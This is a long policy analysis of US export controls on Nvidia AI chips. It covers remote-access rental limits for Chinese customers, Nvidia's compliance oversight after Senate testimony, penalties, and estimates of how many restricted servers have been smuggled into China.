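0.49 × 5,000 × 8 × 15,830 ≈ 310 million TPP

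That is about 26 times the BIS limit. In a small data centre, Nvidia's limit is stricter. The Kuala Lumpur company could rent all 64 of its servers to the Shenzhen company without reaching 12 million TPP, but Nvidia would allow it to rent out only 31.

| H100 servers in the data centre | Most that Nvidia's 49% would allow | Most that BIS allows without a remote access licence | BIS limit as a share of the data centre |
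|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 31 | 64 | 100% |
| 200 | 98 | 94 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 490 | 94 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 2,450 | 94 | 2% |

The two limits coincide at about 193 servers. An operator with more servers than that could have complied fully with Nvidia's demand at the start of November but needed a government licence by the end of the month.

A fixed limit suits the government's purpose better, since what a Chinese company can train depends on how many chips it has and for how long, not on how many other customers the data centre serves. Even so, 94 servers are useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, which it released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which do calculations about as fast as H100s. On 94 servers, or 752 chips, the same work would take:

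2,800,000 ÷ 752 ≈ 3,700 hours, or about five months

V3 is two years old, and the strongest models now need far more computing power. The limit should therefore make it much harder to train such models in any one data centre, while still allowing smaller models to be trained. But it applies to each data centre or linked group, not to each Chinese customer, so one company could exceed it in total by renting from several unrelated operators.

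### The halt in shipments

The five-country licence requirement soon held up deliveries. The halt in server shipments that the Financial Times reported covers the four South-East Asian countries but not Brazil, the fifth country. The rule exempts American-owned buyers, but accounts of the halt do not mention an exception for them.

Nvidia has good reason to be cautious. A late delivery costs it some goodwill and delays its revenue, while shipping without a required licence can bring penalties. The buyers bear most of the cost of waiting. If the Kuala Lumpur company could have rented out all 512 of its chips at $3 an hour, each 30-day month of delay would cost it:

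512 × $3 × 720 hours ≈ $1.1 million

It would also be paying for its empty space in Johor, and perhaps interest on a loan for servers it does not have.

Other operators have the opposite problem. They bought chips for Chinese customers but can no longer rent to them so freely, and some of those chips are now for sale. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Faisal. He also reports that shares in the neoclouds Nebius and CoreWeave had fallen by about 27 and 20 per cent since 13 November. The rule probably doesn't explain all of those falls, because CoreWeave's biggest customers are American and Jensen Huang's resignation and return as Nvidia's chief executive unsettled investors in the same weeks.

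### Customer lists and late data centres

At the end of November, The Information reported that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre meant to house them falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements, so Faisal's summary of the report leaves many details open.

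This is the first of Nvidia's reported checks to directly address who will use the computing power. If the Kuala Lumpur company had to submit such a list, it would have to include the Shenzhen company or lie. Nvidia could add up the capacity for customers with a Chinese parent and compare the total with its own ceiling and the BIS limit.

However, a neocloud's customer list can go out of date, because while some customers sign for five years, others rent a few chips for an afternoon. A new neocloud that is still looking for customers can list only the ones it has, and Nvidia may prefer to supply a competitor that can name all of its customers.

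Neoclouds may also have commercial reasons not to give Nvidia their customer lists. Nvidia has disclosed potential purchasing commitments to neoclouds of up to $32 billion, which depend on each operator obtaining finance, installing the equipment and getting Nvidia's approval. A neocloud without such backing would be giving its most valuable information to a company with a financial interest in its rivals. Contracts with some customers, such as banks, may also forbid it to disclose their names.

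The right to reclaim chips seems mainly a way to avoid wasting scarce hardware. It may also reduce diversion, because servers waiting for an unfinished building sit in a warehouse, where they are harder to inspect. But honest construction projects often run late, sometimes because a power company hasn't connected the site. A lender that accepted the servers as security for a loan will also want to know whether Nvidia could take them away.

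It is unclear whether Nvidia can reclaim chips that the neocloud has already paid for, or only cancel an allocation before delivery. Cancelling would be much simpler, because the neocloud usually owns the machines once a server maker has delivered them. To take them back, Nvidia would need a contract that gives it that right and sets out who refunds the price.

### The objections, and the government's answer

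Cloud operators object that they need the Chinese business. Sputnik reports that one Singapore group told the Financial Times it is hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. "It will definitely hurt business," an operator said of Nvidia's demand. The claim is self-interested but probably true of some companies, and the BIS limit is much harder on the large ones. A neocloud with 1,000 H100 servers that had rented 490 of them to Chinese companies would have to get a licence or find new customers for 396. At $3 per chip per hour, those 396 servers bring in about $83 million a year.

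This objection also supports the government's case. If data centres in South-East Asia can't fill their servers without Chinese customers, then much of the hardware that sellers approved for Malaysia and Singapore has been serving companies that could not have bought it.

The law firm Morrison Foerster raises a different concern, that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that already gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions could reasonably have believed that its rentals were lawful, and will want to know whether BIS now considers past rentals unlawful as well as future ones.

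Richard Rudometkin complained to CRN about another layer of compliance for customers who have already passed screening. Those buyers may have no Chinese customers themselves. His company, International Computer Concepts, is based in Illinois and set up its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia earlier this year. Its customers there don't benefit from buying from an American seller, because the exemption depends on the buyer's parent company.

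The government says the remote access control closes a gap in the old rules. BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls" because a company that needs a licence to buy advanced chips should not be able to rent large numbers of them without one. It says the computing power could help to develop weapons or support cyber-espionage and disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. BIS justifies the five-country requirement separately, citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries. It adds that the United States still wants other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

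That is a convincing reason to limit large rentals to Chinese companies, but it doesn't fully answer Rudometkin. A Malaysian bank that wants four servers for its own use is no more likely to rent them to Shenzhen than a Japanese bank is, yet only the Malaysian bank's supplier needs a licence. The best argument for including the bank is that sellers' screening has failed in the region before. Aperia allegedly convinced three large server makers that it was the end user. With a licence application, officials who earn nothing from the sale would at least have seen that claim. A lighter procedure for small orders would keep most of that benefit while putting less burden on the bank. Rudometkin does not want the rule withdrawn. He called the extra work time-consuming but said he would support it if it got the chips to the right people.

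## Can a seller be trusted to police its own sales?

Nearly every check on a buyer depends on a company that makes money if the buyer passes. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether American companies can "be entrusted with America's most sensitive technology without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

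### What a seller can do that BIS can't

A seller can turn down an order the same afternoon, without proof, because the buyer's answers don't make sense. BIS needs specific facts and the agreement of several agencies before it can put a company on the Entity List, and a prosecutor has to prove a crime. In its July 2026 review, Nvidia dropped more than half of the customers it examined. A government could hardly have done that without giving each of them a reason.

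The seller also sees things that officials don't, such as a customer's orders suddenly tripling, or a customer that bought 200 servers never asking for help with any of them.

However, this is less true of Nvidia than of the companies that build and resell its servers. At the hearing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers don't send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said it was hard to know the end users because "obviously they're not my customers". Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he said the chips were diverted after Nvidia had sold them to computer manufacturers. His confidence therefore applies mainly to the server makers, and it is harder to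 know who buys from them.

### What it costs to refuse a buyer

Suppose a server maker has 100 servers to sell this quarter and orders for 150. It can refuse suspicious orders for 20 servers and still sell all 100. If it has orders for only 100, refusing the same 20 cuts its sales by a fifth. A seller can therefore be strict during a shortage without losing sales, but it may become less strict when supply catches up.

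A shortage also gives the seller little reason to be fair. It loses no money by turning away even an honest neocloud, so it has no commercial reason to spend a week finding out whether a strange ownership chart is innocent, and small buyers are harmed by that caution.

One reason not to trust the seller is that a diverted server brings in as much money as a lawful one. Sales staff commonly earn commission or bonuses on what they sell, so they lose money when an order is refused, even if the company doesn't. They are also paid soon after the sale, while an investigation may take years and the company will usually pay the fine. A company could reduce this problem by holding back part of the commission until the servers pass an inspection.

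A customer also becomes harder to refuse as it grows. The South-East Asian company in the Supermicro case was Supermicro's 11th-biggest customer in the 2024 financial year, with $99.7 million of purchases, according to the indictment as described in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026). Its rapid growth should have worried the compliance staff, but it also made the account more valuable to the rest of Supermicro.

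### The block on Megaspeed

Nvidia's treatment of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, supports both sides. Nvidia says it put Megaspeed on its block list in June 2025, although the company was not on the Entity List and BIS had not sent an "is informed" letter. (BIS uses these letters to tell a seller that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer.) *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Grilled By Senators From Both Parties* (Bourg, 2026) reports that Nvidia acted because Megaspeed had impeded its inspections. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

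If that account is right, Nvidia stopped supplying a suspicious customer without waiting for the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

Nvidia may have acted on what it saw at the data centres, but it already knew that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Huang told senators that he first learned of the investigation in 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Gioino points out that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, a month before the block.

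Even the date of the block is uncertain. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators that he had directed the company to block Megaspeed in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority, which has been highly critical of Nvidia, wrote this summary. If October is correct, Nvidia took five months to act after the request for records.

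Teter also indicated that Nvidia had blocked companies in a former Megaspeed executive's network since November, but might not have told the server makers that supply South-East Asia. A server maker that doesn't know about the block could go on selling to those companies in good faith.

Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips would fill about six servers, worth roughly $3.75 million at October's price of about $600,000 for a B300 system. Repairs or poor records could explain that many at a site with 10,000 chips, where they would be half a per cent of the total, but a customer's failure to locate chips is still a good reason to ask questions.

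In 2025, Nvidia executives met a lawyer and an executive from Megaspeed to discuss an investigation in Singapore. Teter understood that his colleagues wanted him to find out what was going on, and he then asked BIS's enforcement officials, who replied that it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing investigation. When asked whether Huang had wanted him to contact BIS as a favour to the Megaspeed executive, Teter said one "must consider the possibility".

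### How Nvidia's account of diversion changed

In 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) notes that he was not under oath. His position changed most in the first days of December 2026, when he testified to House investigators in private and then to the Senate in public.

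| Date | What Nvidia or Huang said about diversion |
|---|---|
| 2025 | There was "no evidence" of it |
| May 2026 | Nvidia insisted that its partners comply |
| October 2026 | Diversion was insignificant |
| 30 November 2026 | "Possible smuggling and diversion" was a complex issue |
| 1 December 2026, prepared statement | Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge" |
| 1 December 2026, under oath | Some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks |
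| 3 December 2026, written testimony | Huang "did not believe" that Megaspeed was diverting chips |
| 3 December 2026, under oath | "Computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" |

Bourg noticed that the wording about Megaspeed changed between the two prepared statements. On Tuesday, Huang made a qualified claim about what Megaspeed had done, but by Thursday he described only what he had believed.

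Nvidia's main defence also depends on what it believed. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang told the Senate he believed the company had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". Even if that is true, Nvidia could still be liable, because knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that a buyer is diverting chips. BIS could find that the company knew about smuggling even if its manager thought the customer was probably honest but had avoided looking at the evidence.

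Senator Catherine Cortez Masto told Huang that she could not tell "whether it is willful blindness or just plain incompetence". The difference matters legally because BIS can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, while a company that was bad at checking its customers has a better defence. Huang told the House committees that he did not know or recall what due diligence Nvidia had done on Megaspeed, why it had stopped selling to the company or how many chips it had sold. Those answers reflect badly on his supervision but don't show that he avoided finding out.

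Nvidia's denials may have weakened its checks as well as its credibility. If the chief executive says in public that there is no diversion, an employee who reports a suspicious customer is contradicting him. Server makers and resellers also had less reason to spend money on preventing diversion when their main supplier had said there was no evidence of it.

After the hearing, Nvidia said Huang had made clear that the company complies with export law. Mollman and Feldman quote a Justice Department official as saying the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

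### What a violation could cost

A company that breaks American export law can face a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars per violation, whichever is higher. People who break it deliberately can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also ban a company from exporting anything covered by the EAR.

Whether the civil penalty deters a seller depends on its profit and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company unlawfully sells 100 servers for $500,000 each. It takes in $50 million and risks a penalty of $100 million. If the company keeps 10 per cent of the price as profit, the penalty outweighs the profit on average once the chance of paying it exceeds:

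$5 million ÷ $100 million = 5 per cent

If it keeps 60 per cent, the figure is:

$30 million ÷ $100 million = 30 per cent

Server makers generally work on thin margins, while Nvidia keeps much more of what it charges for a chip, so the same maximum penalty deters a server maker more easily. If BIS typically settles for half the maximum, the two figures double to 10 and 60 per cent.

Recent penalties have been much larger than older ones. In July 2025, the Justice Department and BIS announced a $140 million settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, over exports to China. According to Carlson's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), BIS's part of the case depended not only on what the company actually knew but also on what it had reason to know, including what it was aware was highly probable. New Kerala's *US Warns of Tough Export Control Crackdown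 on Dual-Use Tech* describes a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. Even so, the administration told Congress that current penalties are too small to deter violations. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (September 2026) adds that pending bills could raise them further.

Gerut reports that Supermicro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. It paid three American agencies a total of about $455,000 in penalties. According to the sentencing memo, the fines were enough to deter other companies from similar crimes.

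The larger penalties mostly came from cases that were easier to prove than the diversion of an AI server. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks, found that almost all the cases in BIS's early 2026 surge involved goods sent to SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker. SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, so investigators mainly had to show that the goods went to SMIC. In a diversion case, Nvidia may have sold the chips lawfully to a server maker, which sold the servers to a Malaysian company that needed no licence at the time. Unless BIS can show that Nvidia knew where the chips were going, the blame falls on someone further down the supply chain.

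Even a $252 million fine would be small for Nvidia, equal to the price of about 420 B300 systems at $600,000 each. Jefferies' lowest estimate of the revenue Nvidia could lose next year because of the November rule is $44 billion, about 175 times as much. Nvidia therefore has more to fear from rules that close a market than from a fine.

That threat gives Nvidia a reason to stop diversion across the industry, but it is a weaker deterrent for a single reseller. The reseller keeps all the profit from a dubious sale, but if Washington responds with a new licence requirement, it shares the lost business with every other seller in the region, including the honest ones.

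An export ban would badly damage Nvidia or a large server maker, but BIS would find it hard to impose one. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* describes the government's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls for exporting everything from hardware to applications. Banning Nvidia's exports would defeat that policy. Smaller sellers lack that protection, so BIS can threaten them with a ban more credibly.

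### Twenty-five officials abroad

The chance of a penalty depends partly on how many people are looking for violations. In written testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the agency had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas. Kessler (2026) said the enforcement unit had more cases and leads than it could handle and should be "orders of magnitude larger". A year earlier, Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 export control officers abroad. The number seems to have roughly doubled, though the two job titles may not cover quite the same people.

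| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |
| All positions in the enforcement unit | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |

Congress would have to provide the money. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* describes the wider request to raise BIS's total budget from $235 million to $450 million.

If BIS makes about 1,000 end-use checks a year and its 25 overseas officials make nearly all of them, each official makes about 40. At the same rate, 65 officials could make 2,600 a year, but only some of those would be checks on AI servers.

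Even a much larger BIS could not review every sale as closely as the seller can, so sellers will have to do most of the screening, whether or not anyone trusts them. BIS can still check a sample of their work, which would be a better use of 25 people than trying to identify Nvidia's customers on its own.

BIS has reduced its contact with the companies it depends on. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry, and CSIS reports a slowdown in government training and outreach. Fear of a penalty helps only if a seller knows what it is supposed to do. A small reseller that can't get an answer from BIS may refuse every order from Malaysia because that is safer than guessing.

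BIS has also relied on Nvidia for help with the rules. According to the committee's summary of Teter's interview, Kessler gave him draft security conditions in early 2026 for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. To assist Kessler, Teter showed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. At Kessler's request, Teter then explained the companies' position on a call with several US agencies. The company that would profit from the sales was therefore presenting the buyers' case to the officials who would set the conditions, which goes beyond the common practice of asking industry whether a rule is workable.

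### Who Nvidia's compliance staff answer to

Huang testified that Teter had been responsible for export compliance, customer due diligence and dealings with government bodies. Those duties can conflict, because a general counsel defends the company in investigations, while a compliance officer may have to tell the chief executive that an important customer looks like a front company.

The conflict was more serious because Huang had an undisclosed personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive. He told senators that he had not volunteered this to the board and that directors had not asked him directly until recently. Martin reported that the board forced him to resign in November and reinstated him 11 days later. Nvidia announced the first of its new oversight measures while he was away and the rest after he returned.

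On 17 November, Nvidia set up the National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, made up of directors Suzanne Nora Johnson (chair), Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. It will meet at least once a quarter, sometimes without management, and will hire its own outside experts. On 30 November, Nvidia announced new compliance and intelligence posts and gave its chief security officer a direct line to the chief executive.

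| Team or post | Reports to |
|---|---|
| Global Trade Compliance Team | The board committee, and the chief executive on daily operations |
| National Security Team | The board committee, and the chief executive on daily operations |
| Chief compliance officer (new) | The chief executive and the board |
| Chief security officer | The chief executive |
| Vice president of global intelligence and national security (new) | The chief executive |

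The direct line from the trade compliance team to the committee is the most useful change. If a chief executive wants a sale to go ahead, the staff who object can now take the matter to directors who don't run the company. In the Supermicro case, a co-founder allegedly worked to remove his own compliance team's holds on shipments.

The two security and intelligence posts are less independent because both report to Huang. That is normal for posts that mainly protect the company's secrets or deal with intelligence agencies. But Martin reports that the new intelligence team will also assess the national security risk of products, services and customers, and it would be a problem if that team had the last word on customers. At the end of November, Nvidia was still considering outside candidates for chief compliance officer.

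A committee that meets every three months can't decide on individual shipments, which may leave within days. It would have to trust the compliance staff with those decisions and check the record of held shipments at each meeting. The compliance officer's independence will also depend on who can dismiss them and who sets their pay. If Huang decides both, formally reporting to the board may not make the officer much more independent.

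### What the hearing showed about outside pressure

The Senate Banking Committee's official notice, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, lists Huang as the only witness on 3 December. CBS News reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked him whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling. He answered, "Not that I recall," and said that, to his knowledge, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records. The Commerce Department's request in May 2025 went to the company, so his answer could be accurate. But if investigators never questioned him, fear of prosecution can't have put much pressure on him personally.

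Congress is now applying some of that pressure itself. Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve its records, and Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas of its board members. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December. Scott has asked the Commerce Department for a list of every "is informed" letter it has issued since the start of 2025, which should help show what BIS formally told sellers.

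This pressure appears to work. Nvidia reviewed its Asian customers after Washington pressed it to, and announced its November measures just before Huang had to testify. But Congress moves on to other issues, and the White House has been much friendlier to Huang than the Senate has. Mollman and Feldman report that President Trump called Huang twice while he was away from the company. Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return.

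In his written testimony, Huang said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and he promised to share information with the government. The Megaspeed case shows why sharing information matters. BIS was investigating a customer but had not formally told Nvidia to stop supplying it, and Nvidia may not have told its server makers about the blocks it later imposed.

One seller's refusal has little effect if the buyer can go to another seller that doesn't know about it. Sellers are competitors, and competition law may limit their freedom to agree on whom to refuse. BIS could solve this by requiring each seller to report refused orders and the reasons for them. It could then investigate the buyer and, where the evidence justified it, tell every seller that sales to that buyer need a licence. An honest company that a seller had misjudged would also get a chance to explain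 itself to BIS, which wouldn't be choosing between it and another customer.

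## How much restricted hardware still gets through?

Neither Nvidia nor BIS appears to publish an estimate of how many restricted AI servers have reached China. Outside researchers' central estimates start in the low hundreds of thousands of chips, but their ranges are very wide because each method covers only part of the trade.

### The main estimates

The usual baseline is a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS modelled two routes: shell companies that buy small amounts from resellers, and real cloud companies that buy in bulk and pass some of the chips on. The researchers gave each unknown, such as the size of an order, a range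 based on press reports, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

The main 2026 estimate is much larger. *Diversion and resale*, published in April by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent measures computing power, so one B200 counts as more than two H100s. On the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

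One headline figure is almost five times the other, but they cover different periods and use different units. Epoch AI compared them year by year, along with a 2025 estimate that Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, based on the CNAS figure. Epoch AI dates Zakaria's work to April 2025, which would make it largely a forecast. The brackets show each estimate's range.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
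|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The three estimates of the number of chips are fairly close. Most of the remaining gap in computing power comes from Epoch AI's assumption that smugglers moved newer chip models. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, the other two probably did too.

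These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them and estimates the total computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (1.8 to 4.8 million). Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling would be a little under a quarter of that total.

### Counting from court cases

Epoch AI calculated its total in two ways and combined the results. The first method starts with cases alleged in indictments and investigative reporting from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

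The Supermicro case, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the Megaspeed case, at about 111,000, make up 89 per cent of the total on that list. No court has tried either case, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also subtracts about 20 per cent for inaccurate reporting, then scales the result up to account for undetected cases.

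A rough version with middle values shows how this works:

- Supermicro, at three-quarters: 106,000
- Megaspeed, at half: 55,000
- all other cases: 30,000
- total after the 20 per cent reduction: 191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000
- total if investigators detect a quarter of diversion: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 by this method, using detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent. In the rough version, a 10 per cent rate gives 1.5 million and an 80 per cent rate gives 190,000. The simulation's own range is almost the same, at 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI chose its figure of 25 per cent for this rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

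A count of court cases will usually underestimate how much restricted hardware reaches China, because it leaves out undetected smuggling and investigations that are still secret. It can also overestimate the amount if an allegation is false or a server never reached China. The count also lags behind the shipments. For example, prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges almost a year after the shipments they describe in most detail.

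### Asking the sellers

Epoch AI's second method starts with evidence from China, where selling these chips isn't illegal and some sellers will talk to reporters. For example, GamersNexus interviewed middlemen, users and repair shops for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). In 2024, The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors online, and The New York Times counted nearly 100.

The sum multiplies the number of sellers by how much each one sells. For 2024, the middle of Epoch AI's ranges is about 75 sellers with about 1,560 chips a year each. Epoch AI also assumes that 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so:

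75 × 1,560 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents over both years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. One seller's yearly volume ranges from 204 to 12,000 chips, so a few very large dealers could greatly change the estimate.

Sellers' claims probably overstate the supply, partly because several brokers can advertise the same server, and a survey of listings would count it each time. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it called the data patchy and likely unreliable. *倒卖B300*, an October 2026 investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), describes a middleman who flew to Shenzhen after hearing that 1,000 B300 servers were in stock there. He found 40 or 50 people waiting outside a hotel for the owner of some servers, and every one he asked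 was another middleman. After two months he had not completed a sale.

On the other hand, a company that arranges its own imports has no reason to advertise, so interviews with sellers will miss it.

### Customs records and AI models

Customs data can reveal smuggling without relying on smugglers' own accounts. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In September, Epoch AI called this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $500,000 a server, the $3.2 billion gap would equal 6,400 servers, or about 51,000 chips.

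Two countries' figures for the same trade often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Customs offices tend to record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next, so an ordinary server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can appear in one set of figures and not the other. Such mismatches would make the estimate too high. It would be too low if smugglers declared servers as something else. The estimate also covers only one country.

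C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, counted only chips that documents mention by name. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. These figures are close to a minimum, and C4ADS says they "almost certainly understate" the volume, so they are good evidence that diversion happens but almost useless for estimating its scale.

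A newer kind of evidence comes from AI models. Developers start training a model from random numbers that depend partly on the chip that generates them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, looked for traces of those numbers in finished models. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation.

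However, *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) notes that this doesn't show where the training happened, who owned the chips or whether anyone broke the law. The companies could have rented the chips. A White House adviser said last summer that Moonshot had accessed high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). By contrast, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a model with thousands of chips smuggled into China, which Nvidia said "seems far-fetched".

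It is also impossible to tell from a model alone how many chips a country has. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which is about 1,900 chips running for two months, or half as many running for four. Estimates based on training needs therefore give a minimum for the number of chips used, in whatever country they were. These estimates will overstate smuggling if the chips were abroad, and understate it if most smuggled chips are used to run finished models rather than train new ones.

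### What a $2.8 million server shows

Prices are available much sooner than court cases or trade statistics. In early November 2026, the reported black-market price of a B300 system in China reached $2.8 million. The Financial Times compared this with about $600,000 elsewhere, which suggests the system is an eight-chip server, since nothing larger costs that little. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) calls it a "rack" in its headline, but Nvidia's 72-chip racks cost millions even when sold lawfully.

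The lawful price of an eight-chip B300 server in October was therefore about $550,000 to $600,000. 财经杂志 gives the lower figure as the American factory price. The Chinese price was 4.7 to 5.1 times the lawful one. Part of the difference is ordinary tax, since mainland China charges 13 per cent VAT on such imports. Adding VAT to the $600,000 price brings it to $678,000 and lowers the multiple to about 4.1. Memory, storage and networking can also change a server's price considerably, and few of the black-market reports describe them.

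The price had been rising all year. The June figure is from Kuai Keji's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026). The most recent figure is from the South China Morning Post, as cited in 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026). The table converts yuan at about 6.7 to the dollar.

| 2026 | Reported price of a B300 server in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | $0.8–1.0 million | 财经杂志 |
| June | Over $1.1 million | Kuai Keji |
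| September | Over $2.2 million | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October | Over $2.5 million | 财经杂志 |
| Early November | $2.8 million | Downing |
| Late November | Up to $3.4 million | Ferreira |
| Early December | $3 million, but out of stock | 方 |

Most of these are asking prices, and some sellers don't deliver. If a seller agrees to supply a server for 7 million yuan and its market price then rises to 13 million, the seller can pay a 30 per cent penalty of 2.1 million, sell to somebody else and still make 3.9 million more than by honouring the contract. Middlemen told 财经杂志 that many of the servers available for immediate sale came from broken contracts like this.

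A large premium shows that the servers are scarce and risky to supply. The risk of seizure can explain only part of it. A smuggler who pays $600,000 a server and loses one in five breaks even at $750,000. The break-even price would reach $2.8 million only if the smuggler lost nearly four in five. The rest of the premium pays middlemen, compensates people for risking prison, and reflects how badly buyers want the few servers available.

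The price doesn't show how many servers get through. Suppose 5,000 arrive in one year, when buyers want 6,000, and 8,000 arrive the next, when buyers want 20,000. The price would rise steeply even though smuggling had grown by only 60 per cent. Past prices are also a reason for caution. In 2024, banned Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. ARPU's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips* puts the price of an eight-chip Blackwell server in China at a little over $600,000 in early 2025. Epoch AI thinks that smuggling increased from 2024 to 2025.

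Stronger demand, a tighter rental market and better checks probably all pushed the price up in 2026. The tighter rental market is the easiest to see in the data. After BIS restricted remote access in mid-November, the price of renting a B300 rose by nearly 10 per cent in China, while in the United States it fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that Asian data centres were trying to sell their capacity to American customers. Chinese companies that could no longer rent those machines had to compete for the ones in China.

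But that can't explain the $2.5 million price on 10 October, which came before BIS issued its rule and before Nvidia reportedly told cloud providers to limit their Chinese business.

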